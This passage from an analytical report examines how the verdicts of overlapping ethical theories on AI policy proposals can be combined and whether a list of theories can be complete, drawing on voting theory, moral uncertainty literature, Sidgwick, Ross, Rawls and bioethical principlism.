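|---|---|
| +2 (indirect support) | Virtue ethics, existentialist ethics |
| +1 (conditional support) | Utilitarianism, deontology, ethics of care, natural law theory, environmental ethics, pragmatism |
| −3 (directly against) | Rights-based ethics, social contract theory, Rawlsian justice |

Khan and Prithula don't report averages, so every mean of these scores in this report is the report's own simple arithmetic on their published codes.

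| Set | Mean |
|---|---|
| All eleven theories | +0.09 |
| Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics | +1.33 |
| Those three with care ethics and Rawlsian justice | +0.40 |
| Rights-based ethics, social contract theory and Rawlsian justice | −3.00 |
| Four families with equal weight | −0.21 |
| All eleven, using the codes from the table of explanations | −0.36 |

The four families are utilitarianism with pragmatism, deontology with rights-based ethics and natural law, virtue ethics with care ethics, and social contract theory with Rawlsian justice. The last row differs from the first only because Khan and Prithula's two tables often give different codes for the same judgement.

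An industry lobbyist could use the three textbook theories and report clear support for the proposal. A consumer group could use the three theories that oppose it, with a respectable reason for choosing them. Whether an industry should police itself is a question about institutions, and Khan and Prithula describe these three as the theories that deal with structural fairness, collective obligations and rights.

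The mean for all eleven is so close to zero that one more entry can change its sign. A second version of Rawls's theory with the same score would lower the mean to −0.17, and a second version of utilitarianism would raise it to +0.17. The scale also affects the mean, since one theory that is directly against the proposal cancels three that conditionally support it.

### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman studied a similar problem in elections. In "Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules" (1987), he recalls running for class treasurer at age twelve against a girl called Michelle. He also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. The two girls split their supporters, and he won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman calls candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone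 never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other candidate wins if none of them does.

The theories in an evaluation set are more like voters than candidates, because they are used to judge the proposals. Copying a theory therefore has the opposite effect from copying a candidate. Charlotte took votes away from Michelle, but a theory that repeats Rawls adds another −3 in the same direction. Two people who agree should still have two votes in an election because each has a right to one, but this reason doesn't apply to theories. The evaluator can therefore require that adding an exact copy of a theory already in the set not change the result.

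The ordinary mean fails this test. The highest and lowest scores pass because adding a copy of a theory can't change either one. The median can fail, but it is harder to change. The median of the eleven scores on self-regulation is +1, and it would take five extra copies of Rawls to make it negative, while one extra copy is enough to make the mean negative.

### The effective number of theories

Most overlapping theories are not exact copies, so it helps to have a measure of degree. If *k* theories have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent theories is:

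k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose the scores of *k* theories have the same variance, σ², and every two theories correlate at *r*. The variance of their mean is then σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. The mean of *m* uncorrelated theories would have a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the formula *m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so five uncorrelated theories count as five, and five identical ones count as one.

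For utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and Rawlsian justice, the average correlation (*r*) over Khan and Prithula's fourteen propositions is 0.74. The effective number of theories is therefore 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.74), or about 1.26. Without the three objections to regulation, which inflate the correlations, *r* falls to 0.52 and the effective number rises to about 1.6. Adding more theories of the same kind would hardly raise the effective number, because it approaches 1/*r* as the number of theories grows. At *r* = 0.74, even a hundred theories would have an effective number below 1.4.

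These values are rough, because the formula assumes all the theories' scores vary equally, but the Rawlsian scores have more than seven times the variance of the utilitarian ones. A low effective number doesn't mean the evaluator can safely drop a theory. Deontology and Rawlsian justice correlate at 0.87 over the fourteen propositions, yet they differ by four points on self-regulation.

Correlation does not always mean redundancy. Two accurate thermometers in the same garden will agree almost perfectly over a year, so the formula would count them as little more than one. But someone who reads both can discover that one has broken. The second thermometer's value as a check depends on whether the two instruments' errors are correlated. The evaluator would need to know the right verdicts already to find out whether ethical theories have correlated errors. The formula measures how varied their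 scores are, but it can't distinguish agreement due to a shared bias from agreement due to a shared insight.

### Splitting the favourite theory

Instead of averaging theories, someone who has to act under moral uncertainty could follow the one she finds most credible, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. A clone then causes a different problem, because it divides the credence, or degree of belief, that the original theory would have had.

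*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory one has most credence in, she should kill. Sophie then learns that there are two slightly different versions of her utilitarianism, and she gives each 30%. Non-consequentialism is now her favourite theory, so she must not kill. She is as confident as before that killing is right in this case, but the recommendation has changed because she has divided one theory into two.

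Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the approach in "In Defence of My Favourite Theory" (2014), proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Sophie is certain her two utilitarianisms will never disagree in her life, she should count them as one and keep her original 60%.

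The rule causes problems when versions of a theory differ only in rare cases. Tracy has to choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence in prioritarianism is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. All of them favour the equal distribution, but the rule counts them separately because they disagree in a few unusual cases. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and she must follow it although she is 98% sure that it is wrong.

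Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this objection fails. If the critics believe that the 98 versions belong together, they must have some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If they believe that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, they have switched to My Favourite Option, which Gustafsson argues can lead an agent to make a series of choices that leaves her worse off than she needed to be. He also suggests that it may be fair to put a theory at a disadvantage for containing an arbitrary number, such as the exact priority it gives to the worse off.

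His reply doesn't give the evaluator a way to group theories. He only points out that her critics would need one too. It also seems wrong to penalise prioritarians as a group for admitting that they don't know one number.

Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose a health minister has 50% credence in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon move her to 60% in one of them. Whichever it is, she will then have to choose between a bold policy, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe policy, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold one. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so by its standard the plan to choose the bold policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while the safe plan is worth 4. The same is true by the standard of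 the second theory, so the minister is following a plan that is worse according to both theories.

My Favourite Option solves the problem of splitting. Sophie has a 60% chance of acting rightly if she kills, however many versions of utilitarianism she distinguishes. But it doesn't account for how wrong an act might be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters and has medicine she can give to a person, to a chimpanzee, or to both. Giving it all to either one has an even chance of being right and an even chance of being extremely wrong, while sharing it is certain to be slightly wrong. Sharing looks like the sensible hedge, but My Favourite Option rules it out because it has no chance of being right.

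### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A theory's choiceworthiness score says how strongly it favours an option. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ credence in theory *i* × score of A under theory *i*

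Splitting a theory into versions that give an option the same score doesn't change this sum. If utilitarianism has 60% credence and gives an option a score of *s*, it contributes 0.6*s*. Two versions with 30% credence each and the same score contribute 0.3*s* + 0.3*s*, which is also 0.6*s*.

The self-regulation example shows how this differs from averaging a list. Suppose an evaluator uses the codes as choiceworthiness scores, although Khan and Prithula's scoring rules don't really justify that, and gives the usual five theories 20% each. The total is +0.40. She then adds rights-based ethics and social contract theory. If she weights all seven equally, the total falls to −0.57. If she instead decides that the two additions develop the same outlook as Rawls, and divides his 20% among the three, the total stays at +0.40.

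She may have good reason to do neither. Rights-based ethics isn't a version of Rawls's theory, and if she had overlooked it, she should probably take some credence from every other theory and give it to this one. The method doesn't determine how much, but it requires her to judge how likely a view is rather than count its entries on her list.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) implements this method in software, with one language model for each of three theories: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Each theory gets a weight of 1 because roughly equal shares of philosophers support each family. The procedure merges theories whose scores are comparable and adds up their weights. If someone later entered act and rule utilitarianism separately with a weight of 1 each, the merged theory would have a weight of 2, and utilitarianism would be counted twice.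 To avoid this, they would have to divide the original weight of 1 between the two entries.

Expected choiceworthiness also depends on theories using comparable scales. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is a 50% chance they are home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a deontological one.

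| Option | Utilitarian score (99%) | Deontological score (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because a theory it almost entirely rejects assigns large numbers to the outcomes. Clones are a minor worry by comparison, since a single theory can dominate the result this way. Khan and Prithula's scale prevents this because it runs only from −3 to 3, but for the same reason it can't represent a theory on which one case matters far more than another.

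Szabo and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted mean with a weighted median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores. With the median, the robot goes left. Takeshita and colleagues instead divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that no theory gains influence from the size of its numbers. Gustafsson's objection about the new argument also applies to their method, because he directs it at methods that avoid comparing the stakes across theories.

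### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) offered a different model, a metaphor that he said seemed roughly right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the parliament decides what to do. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends a version that uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

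Splitting a theory doesn't change its strength here either. Sophie's utilitarians have 60 of 100 seats, and if they form two parties of 30, all 60 still vote for the killing. In the self-regulation case with five equally credible theories, 80 delegates are in favour and Rawls's 20 are against. Dividing those 20 seats with the rights theorists and social contract theorists doesn't change the result.

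The two methods differ in how they handle strong objections. If Rawls's score were −6 instead of −3, expected choiceworthiness would fall from +0.40 to −0.20, reversing the verdict. In the parliament, his delegates would still have 20 seats. To defeat self-regulation, they would have to offer the others a deal, such as supporting a different motion in return for votes against it. Each delegate needs to know how much each motion matters by her own theory's standards, but nobody has to compare Rawls's units with Bentham's. This is an advantage, although trading makes the outcome depend on which other motions are available.

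The voting rule matters as well. Suppose 30 delegates support self-regulation and 70 oppose it, but of those 70, 25 want a national regulator, 23 an international one and 22 stricter courts. If the option with the most votes wins and the delegates don't coordinate, self-regulation wins. This is Tideman's problem again, with similar options dividing the vote. Under proportional chances voting, self-regulation has a 30% chance whether or not its opponents split. But someone who wants to be confident that she is acting well may dislike a 30% chance of an outcome that most of the parliament rejects.

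Another way to model agreement is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the two methods by asking people to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposals chosen by the product. A city council could take this as evidence of what its residents would accept as fair. It is weaker evidence about how to combine theories, because theories, unlike patients, have no claim to be treated fairly.

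### Weighting by family

An evaluator without credences can still limit double counting by giving each family of theories equal weight, so that listing more versions of a family doesn't increase its influence. She can also fix the weights before seeing any scores, which makes it harder to adjust them to get the result she wants.

It is hard to decide which family each theory belongs to, and the choice can change the combined verdict. With rights-based ethics in the deontological family, the mean for self-regulation was −0.21. Some philosophers would put rights-based ethics with social contract theory instead, which changes the mean to +0.13. The four families also leave out environmental and existentialist ethics. Keeping the original grouping and adding these two as separate families gives a mean of +0.36.

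Averaging within a family can also hide disagreement. Deontology and natural law theory conditionally support self-regulation, while rights-based ethics directly opposes it. Their average is a mild −0.33, which matches none of the three positions. The evaluator also has to defend giving the families equal weight. An evaluator who is hedging between theories and finds one family much more plausible than the others shouldn't weight them equally.

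### Merging clones

She can instead merge only the theories with nearly identical scores, which removes the most obvious double counting and leaves the rest of the set unchanged. Merging utilitarianism with pragmatism, and rights-based ethics with social contract theory, leaves nine entries and raises the mean from +0.09 to +0.33.

Both pairs have identical scores, so the choice is easy. For other pairs she needs a cutoff. Rawlsian justice correlates at about 0.96 with the merged rights and contract entry, so she might set the cutoff at 0.955 to include it. But virtue ethics correlates at 0.96 with both deontology and care ethics, so all three would merge too, even though deontology and care ethics correlate with each other just below the cutoff. Six entries would remain, with a mean of +0.56, and deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics would share one of them mostly because they agree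 about easy propositions.

Merging two theories is safest when both their reasons and their scores support it. Two versions of act utilitarianism that differ only in cases outside the evaluation are good candidates. Utilitarianism and pragmatism are weaker candidates, because their identical scores may come from the scorers rather than the theories. An evaluator who merges two theories for the calculation can still report both sets of reasons.

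### Leaving out one theory at a time

A more modest approach is to keep the whole set, recalculate the mean leaving out one theory at a time, and report the range of results. For self-regulation, the eleven means run from −0.10 to +0.40. Since the range includes zero, she should say that the average doesn't settle whether the theories support the proposal. The method is easy to check, and it doesn't require her to decide which theories belong together.

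Removing one theory at a time works badly when a view has several clones, because the others stay in place. Without Rawls the mean is +0.40, but without all three opponents it is +1.25. She should therefore also leave out groups of similar theories, which means deciding on the groups after all. The method also can't show her the effect of a theory she never included.

### Overlap as a check

Khan and Prithula would resist removing any overlap. They say that several members of each group serve "robust moral triangulation". An evaluator might trust a verdict more if several theories reach it by different routes. Suppose a rights theorist rejects self-regulation because it would leave people harmed by AI without a legal remedy, and a contract theorist rejects it because only a public authority can legitimately enforce rules. A critic who refutes one argument still has to answer the other.

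Overlap can also expose scoring mistakes. If two theories that usually agree differ by four points, someone should check whether the difference is real. Merging the theories at the start would hide that difference.

An evaluator may learn little from a second theory if the same person scored both. Even with separate scorers, she can use the second theory to raise or lower her confidence in a verdict without counting it as a second vote for that verdict.

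### Reporting the disagreement

Instead of averaging the verdicts, the evaluator can also describe which theories disagree and why. Near-duplicate theories then do little harm, since a reader can see that their verdicts rest on the same reason. The evaluator also avoids having to compare the theories' scales.

For self-regulation, the pattern of verdicts is more useful than the mean because it shows the evaluator which part of the dispute she could investigate and which part is about who should have authority. Six of the eight supporting theories support it only conditionally. Khan and Prithula explain that, for utilitarianism, self-regulation must actually prevent harm and work better than outside enforcement. For pragmatism, it must produce measurable results and adapt when it fails. These theories don't support the proposal as it stands, and evidence that voluntary codes fail would be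 a reason to oppose it under them. Evidence that the codes work wouldn't settle every objection from the opposing theories. A contract theorist may still think that a company shouldn't judge its own conduct, and Rawls's followers would ask whether the codes protect the people with the least power.

The main objection to giving only a list of reasons is that somebody usually has to decide. A minister who receives the list will combine the reasons somehow, perhaps by counting eight theories against three, and near-duplicate theories will again affect the result. An explicit average at least lets others see the weights and challenge them.

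How far this objection applies depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know who would object to self-regulation needs only the pattern, and an examiner who tests reasoning within each theory has nothing to combine. A hedger, who has to reach a decision, can start from the pattern, assign her credences to views rather than to entries on a list, and check whether reasonable changes in those credences reverse the result. If they do, she should choose a policy she can correct later, such as self-regulation for a year with an outside audit and a public regulator ready to take over.

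## What completeness can mean, and how lists have been defended

No matter how an evaluator combines her theories, the result can't reflect a theory she left out, so she may want to claim that her set is complete. People can mean at least six things by this, and evidence for one may not support the others. The claims differ mainly in their reference class, the body of theories, views or considerations that the set has to cover.

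### Six claims of completeness

| Claim | Reference class | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The headings are logically exhaustive | Every possible theory | A proof that a theory outside one heading must fall under another |
| The set contains every known theory | Theories that people have already stated | A documented search, with a rule for counting versions |
| The set takes in everything morally relevant | Considerations such as suffering, promises and need | A moral argument that nothing else matters |
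| The set represents a population | The views those people hold | A survey that leaves room for unexpected answers |
| The set covers the verdicts | Possible answers to the cases | A comparison of the theories' answers with the possible ones |
| The set is sufficient for its purpose | Whatever the purpose requires | Evidence that the set does its job |

Suppose a hospital judges its ventilator policy by the five usual theories and calls the set complete. If it means that the set contains every known theory, it must have searched for others and recorded where it looked, in which languages and up to what date. It also has to decide whether to count broad families of theories or specific versions, because five families might include most of what Western moral philosophers have written, while five versions would leave out hundreds of others.

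If the hospital means that the set covers everything morally relevant, a search can't show whether the set is complete. Bentham thought that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so his theory alone would be a complete set by his standard. Ross would object that it leaves out promises. The hospital would have to settle this dispute, one of the central ones in ethics, before it could know whether its set was complete.

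A survey could support the claim that the set represents the views of the hospital's patients, as long as patients could give answers the organisers hadn't listed. But the set could represent every patient's views and still contain no true theory.

Claiming that a set of theories is sufficient for a purpose is more modest than claiming that it is complete. An examiner who has taught her students Bentham, Kant and Aristotle needs those three theories, and adding Confucius would make her test worse. She can state the set's purpose and look for evidence that the set serves it, but she can't assume that the same set would suffice for someone else's purpose.

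### Consequentialist or not

Once we have defined consequentialism, it follows logically that every possible ethical theory is either consequentialist or not. An evaluator could therefore use these two headings and truthfully say that no theory falls outside them.

Kant's remark about the soul in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) helps explain why this achieves so little. He points out that calling the soul "non-mortal" only places it among the infinitely many things that remain when we take away everything mortal. We could take away more of these things and still learn nothing positive about the soul.

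"Not consequentialist" works in the same way. It includes Kant's ethics, Ross's duties, divine command theory and the rule that we should do whatever the tallest person in the room wants. The nurse can't apply "not consequentialist" to her two patients, because these theories can give different verdicts and the heading itself gives none.

Someone could easily misuse the division by putting one theory under each heading, such as Bentham's and Kant's, and wrongly claiming that the two theories cover everything because the headings do.

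Adding more divisions doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator could also ask whether a theory allows people to favour their families, and whether it evaluates acts before character. Three yes-or-no questions give eight boxes, and every theory belongs in exactly one of them. But some boxes may be empty, and others may contain dozens of theories that disagree with each other.

She could instead use positive headings, such as outcomes, duty and character. These describe the theories more fully, but they are no longer logically guaranteed to cover every theory. She would need an argument that every theory must start from one of the three, and Virginia Held, who starts from caring relationships, would reject it.

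### Fourteen questions and 16,384 patterns

Someone might call a set of theories complete because it gives a verdict on every case. Act utilitarianism can do this alone, at least if we know all the facts, so a set doesn't need more than one theory to be complete in this sense.

We could instead require that, for each case, every possible answer is given by some theory in the set. This is also too easy to satisfy if the questions have yes-or-no answers. Suppose we add to Bentham's theory an invented opposite, on which an act is permissible if and only if it does *not* maximise well-being. Every act is permissible on one theory and impermissible on the other, so one of them must be right about it. Nobody would accept these two theories as a complete set, because the second is absurd and we still don't know which to believe about any particular act.

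A person's moral view consists of more than one answer. She may support a kill switch for AI systems and oppose free access to them, while her neighbour thinks the reverse. If we ask each of them about all fourteen of Khan and Prithula's propositions, and allow only "yes" or "no", the number of possible patterns is

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁴ = 16,384

Each theory gives one pattern, so Bentham's theory and its opposite cover two, and eleven theories cover at most eleven. Covering every pattern would require 16,384 theories, and each additional question would double that number. With the seven codes that Khan and Prithula use, there are 7¹⁴ patterns, or about 678 billion.

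Their own set covers very few. If we read every degree of support in Khan and Prithula's summary table as "yes" and every degree of opposition as "no", ten of the theories produce only three patterns:

| Pattern | Theories |
|---|---|
| Yes to all fourteen propositions | Utilitarianism, natural law theory, pragmatism, existentialist ethics |
| No to the three objections to regulation and social business, yes to the rest | Deontology, virtue ethics, ethics of care |
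| No to those objections and to industry self-regulation, yes to the rest | Rights-based ethics, social contract theory, Rawlsian justice |

Environmental ethics is neutral about labelling AI-generated material and otherwise follows the second pattern. None of the eleven theories is scored as opposing any of the eight controls, free access or open-source software, so the set includes no opposing answer on ten of the fourteen propositions. A civil liberties campaigner might oppose the kill switch because a government could use it to silence its critics, but no theory in the table represents that view. A rights theorist could easily make the same argument, so the gap may be in the scoring rather than the list of theories.

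Requiring all 16,384 patterns would be unreasonable, because many are arbitrary and perhaps nobody has ever held them. The evaluator could require only the patterns that a reasonable moral view might produce, but she would first have to know which moral views are reasonable, and she wanted the set to help her find that out. Or she could require only the patterns that people actually hold, but then she would need a survey.

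### Lists derived from a principle

People have defended lists of ethical theories as complete in two main ways. Some claim completeness by derivation, meaning that a principle of division shows there can be no further kinds of theory. Others claim completeness by enumeration, meaning that a survey of known theories has left out nothing that matters.

Kant explained why he preferred derivation when he criticised Aristotle's list of categories, the most general concepts we use to think about things, such as substance and quantity. Aristotle first found ten and later believed he had discovered five more. Kant complained that Aristotle had no principle and "merely picked them up as they came his way". He thought the list therefore included some concepts that didn't belong, mixed basic concepts with derived ones, and left out some basic ones. Someone who collects concepts this way can't know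 when she has found them all, or explain why she has found these and not others.

Kant proposed to derive the categories instead:

1. The understanding thinks by making judgements.
2. Every judgement has a quantity, a quality, a relation and a modality, and each of these has three forms, which makes twelve in all.
3. Each form corresponds to one basic concept. For example, judgements of the form "if A, then B" correspond to the concept of cause and effect.
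4. There are therefore exactly twelve categories.

The second step is the weakest. Kant took most of his table of judgements from the logic of his time, and Hegel objected that Kant had simply found it ready-made, as Aristotle had found his categories. Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic in 1879, thought the distinction between Kant's three forms of relation was only grammatical. If Hegel and Frege are right, Kant's list of categories is no more secure than one he might have merely collected. A derivation can prove a list complete only if its principle is correct and produces the whole list.

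A similar derivation in ethics would start from something that every ethical theory must do. Sidgwick comes fairly close in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He defines a "method" as a rational procedure for working out what we ought to do, and reduces the main methods to three: egoism, utilitarianism and intuitionism. Intuitionism here means following moral rules that we can recognise as binding without calculating their consequences.

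Sidgwick starts with the ends that people treat as ultimate, and keeps only those that common sense accepts as rational. Many people sacrifice health and happiness for fame, but he knows of nobody who has seriously argued that fame is worth having for its own sake. This leaves happiness and excellence. Happiness gives two methods, because we can aim at our own or at everyone's. We could also aim at the happiness of our family or nation, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to stop there.

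Excellence doesn't divide in the same way. Sidgwick says no moralist has told people to sacrifice their own virtue to make others more virtuous. Since virtue is the most important part of excellence, and largely consists in following moral rules, he treats the pursuit of excellence as a form of intuitionism.

Later in the book, Sidgwick connects happiness, excellence and duty with basic distinctions in human life. He links excellence to the person who lasts through time, duty to her actions and happiness to her feelings. This looks more like a derivation, because it suggests why there should be three ultimate reasons for acting. But he recognises that many people would add others, such as God's will, self-realisation or life according to nature.

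Sidgwick replies that to follow God's will, we have to find out what God wants. If we use reason, we will probably conclude that God wants us to be happy, to become better people or to follow certain rules, and these aims all fall under his three methods. If we rely on revelation, we may get a different answer, but Sidgwick says this is beyond the range of his study. He has therefore given a reason for leaving out someone who rests on Saturday only because scripture tells her to, but he hasn't shown that her method is one of his three.

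Sidgwick also admits that his classification depends on what he is classifying. He puts methods first, so egoism and utilitarianism are separate while excellence falls under intuitionism. If he put ultimate reasons first, egoism and utilitarianism would belong together, because both aim at pleasure, and excellence would need its own heading. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, asks why Sidgwick has three methods but thinks only two of them, egoism and an impartial concern for the good, are grounded in practical reason. Counting only those two would change the number of entries again.

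The list is short partly because intuitionism is so broad. Kant, Ross and a Confucian who thinks a son must protect his father could all count as intuitionists. An evaluator who included one "intuitionist" theory would have little reason to think she had represented the others.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad was more cautious. *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (Broad, 1930) discusses Spinoza, Butler, Hume, Kant and Sidgwick, whom Broad chose for their eminence and the wide differences between them. He thought the five gave a fair idea of the range of possible views, but warned at the start of the book that they "by no means exhaust all the alternatives". An evaluator who wants to expose disagreement could choose theories in the same way, because theories that differ greatly can show how wide the range is, even though they leave gaps.

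In the closing chapter, "Sketch of the Main Problems of Ethics", Broad classifies answers to general questions, such as whether we can analyse ethical terms like "good" completely in non-ethical terms. Naturalists think we can, and non-naturalists disagree. Broad further divides naturalism by whether the analysis appeals to God, to biology or society, or to psychology.

Naturalism and non-naturalism together cover every possible answer, but this doesn't help the nurse. Bentham is commonly read as a naturalist, and Sidgwick certainly wasn't one, but both were utilitarians, so they would probably agree about the ventilator. A set with one naturalist and one non-naturalist could therefore contain the same theory of right action twice.

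Broad had already suggested another division in his chapter on Sidgwick, between teleological theories, which judge acts by their results, and deontological theories. He warned that pure examples were ideal limits and that most actual theories were mixed. His own view was also mixed, since he thought an act's rightness depends on both its results and how well it fits the situation. An evaluator who represented each side with a pure theory would leave out mixed theories, which Broad thought were the most common kind.

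In "Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so there should be as many types of morality as there are types of cooperation. They derive seven types from game theory and biology: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

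Curry and colleagues tested the theory on ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies. The descriptions contained 962 moral judgements about the seven kinds of behaviour, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where some people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. This is impressive evidence that people widely regard the seven kinds of behaviour as good, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because the researchers searched only for these seven. They later wrote that there were "at least seven" types of cooperation.

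The derivation also depends on the claim that morality is about cooperation. Most people think it is wrong to torture a stray dog, although the dog will never return a favour or respect their property. Curry could explain this judgement as a side effect of feelings that evolved for cooperation, or deny that it is strictly a moral one. Someone who thinks the dog's pain matters in itself will still think the list is missing a type.

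Even if Curry's list is complete, it describes only what people regard as moral. Many societies admire deference to superiors, but it doesn't follow that a nurse ought to obey a doctor who wants to give the ventilator to his friend. An evaluator could use the seven types to check whether her cases cover familiar moral concerns, but she couldn't treat them as seven ethical theories.

### Lists drawn up by enumeration

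In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) lists the duties of keeping promises, repairing wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others. He offers the list "without claiming completeness or finality", and never claimed to have a principle that would guarantee completeness. He denies that the list is arbitrary, because each duty rests on a circumstance that clearly matters morally. The lecture notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* summarise his position as a claim that the list is accurate as far as it goes.

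This is a coherent position, since a list can have gaps without containing mistakes. But critics have complained that Ross gives us no way to argue about what belongs on it. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, a defence of Ross, answers that he was looking for the basic duties from which we can derive the rest. The duty to obey the law, for example, doesn't need its own place on the list because it comes from gratitude for what the state has given us, an implicit promise to obey and the good that laws do.

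We can therefore argue that the list is too long because one of its duties derives from another, or too short because it leaves out a duty that we can't derive from those on it. Ross himself cut the list to five basic duties after he came to think that making rewards fit merit and improving oneself were both ways of doing good.

Ross sorts some duties by whether they rest on my own earlier acts or on other people's, but *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* points out that these headings don't determine which duties belong under them. Gratitude rests on the good other people have done me. A duty of revenge would rest on the harm they have done me, so it would fit under the same heading. We leave it out because we don't think there is such a duty.

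Parents pose a more serious challenge to Ross's list. He says that the relation of child to parent is the foundation of a duty, but his list has no entry for families. Gratitude may explain what a grown child owes her parents, but it can't explain what a father owes his newborn daughter, and his general duty to do good applies to other people's babies too. Ross could say that the father implicitly promised to look after his daughter by having her. This is less convincing if the pregnancy was an accident, yet most people would think he still had a special duty to her. A care ethicist would add this duty to the list, and Ross could agree, since he doesn't claim that his list is complete.

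Rawls also used a list that he knew to be incomplete. In section 21 of *A Theory of Justice*, the people behind the veil of ignorance choose from a short list of conceptions of justice. It contains:

- Rawls's two principles;
- mixed views that keep his first principle but replace part or all of the second with average utility, with or without limits such as a guaranteed minimum;
- total utility, average utility and perfectionism, the view that society should promote human excellence;
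- intuitionist views that balance several principles against one another;
- three forms of egoism.

Rawls would have preferred a choice among all possible conceptions of justice. But he saw no obvious way to describe them all, and he thought the people choosing might overlook the best one. There might also be no best one, since for each conception there might be a better one. He admitted that a short list was unsatisfactory, but for the time being he saw no alternative to such rough methods.

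Rawls's conclusion is therefore comparative. If his argument works, people behind the veil would prefer his two principles to the others on the list, but they might prefer something that isn't on it. The list omits, for example, Robert Nozick's view that a distribution is just if people acquired their property fairly and exchanged it voluntarily. Rawls could add this view and argue that people behind the veil would reject it because they might turn out to own nothing. His argument would then cover one more rival, but the list would still be incomplete.

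An evaluator can report her results in the same way. She can defend the claim that none of these five theories permits the policy, even if there are a hundred other theories.

In medicine, the best-known list is in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Its four principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The Belmont Report, an American statement on research ethics from the same year, has only three, because it treats avoiding harm as part of doing good. Under both, a researcher should not give a volunteer a dangerous drug without good reason. As with Ross's duties, the number of entries can change while what they cover stays the same.

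K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert raised a different objection in "A Critique of Principlism" (1990). They argued that the four principles are only headings for topics a doctor should think about. A doctor can use the principle of justice as a reminder to consider fair distribution, but not to work out which distribution is fair. If two patients needed the only free ventilator, she could appeal to justice to support a coin toss, a queue or choosing the patient with the better chance of survival. Clouser and Gert also objected that the principles come from different theories and that nothing connects them or resolves their conflicts.

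Beauchamp and Childress can answer that people must make the principles more specific before they apply them. A hospital could decide, for example, that justice requires a lottery between patients with similar chances. This makes the principles more useful, but the hospital needs further moral arguments for choosing the lottery. A checklist could therefore include every relevant topic and still leave the verdict open.

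Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls extended the list in "A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society" (2019). They compared 47 principles from six documents on AI ethics and found that most fitted under the four principles of bioethics. They added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it.

Suppose an AI system recommends against giving a patient a ventilator. She will want to know why, and whom she can challenge if the system has made a mistake. The four older principles don't mention either of these, so Floridi and Cowls had good reason to add an entry to a checklist for AI developers.

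Explicability may not be a new basic principle. A patient needs an explanation partly to make her own decisions and partly so that someone can discover errors and unfair treatment. We could derive these demands from autonomy, avoiding harm and justice, much as Ross derived the duty to obey the law. Floridi and Cowls think that explicability helps people apply the other four principles. Those four might therefore cover every basic consideration and still be incomplete as a checklist.

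The comparison also covered only what six documents contained. If they all left out the suffering of animals, for example, sorting their 47 principles wouldn't have revealed the omission.

### Khan and Prithula's argument about mature theories

Khan and Prithula first describe their set as giving "reasonably complete ethical coverage", but later make much stronger claims. They say that their theories unite duty, outcomes, character, care, justice and rights, which is a claim about considerations, and that the set spans the full range of major ethical viewpoints. When they call the set sufficient, they mean that no major, mature theory is missing, not that it is enough for judging AI policy.

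Their argument for this last claim seems to be:

1. A set is complete if it contains every major, mature theory that stands on its own.
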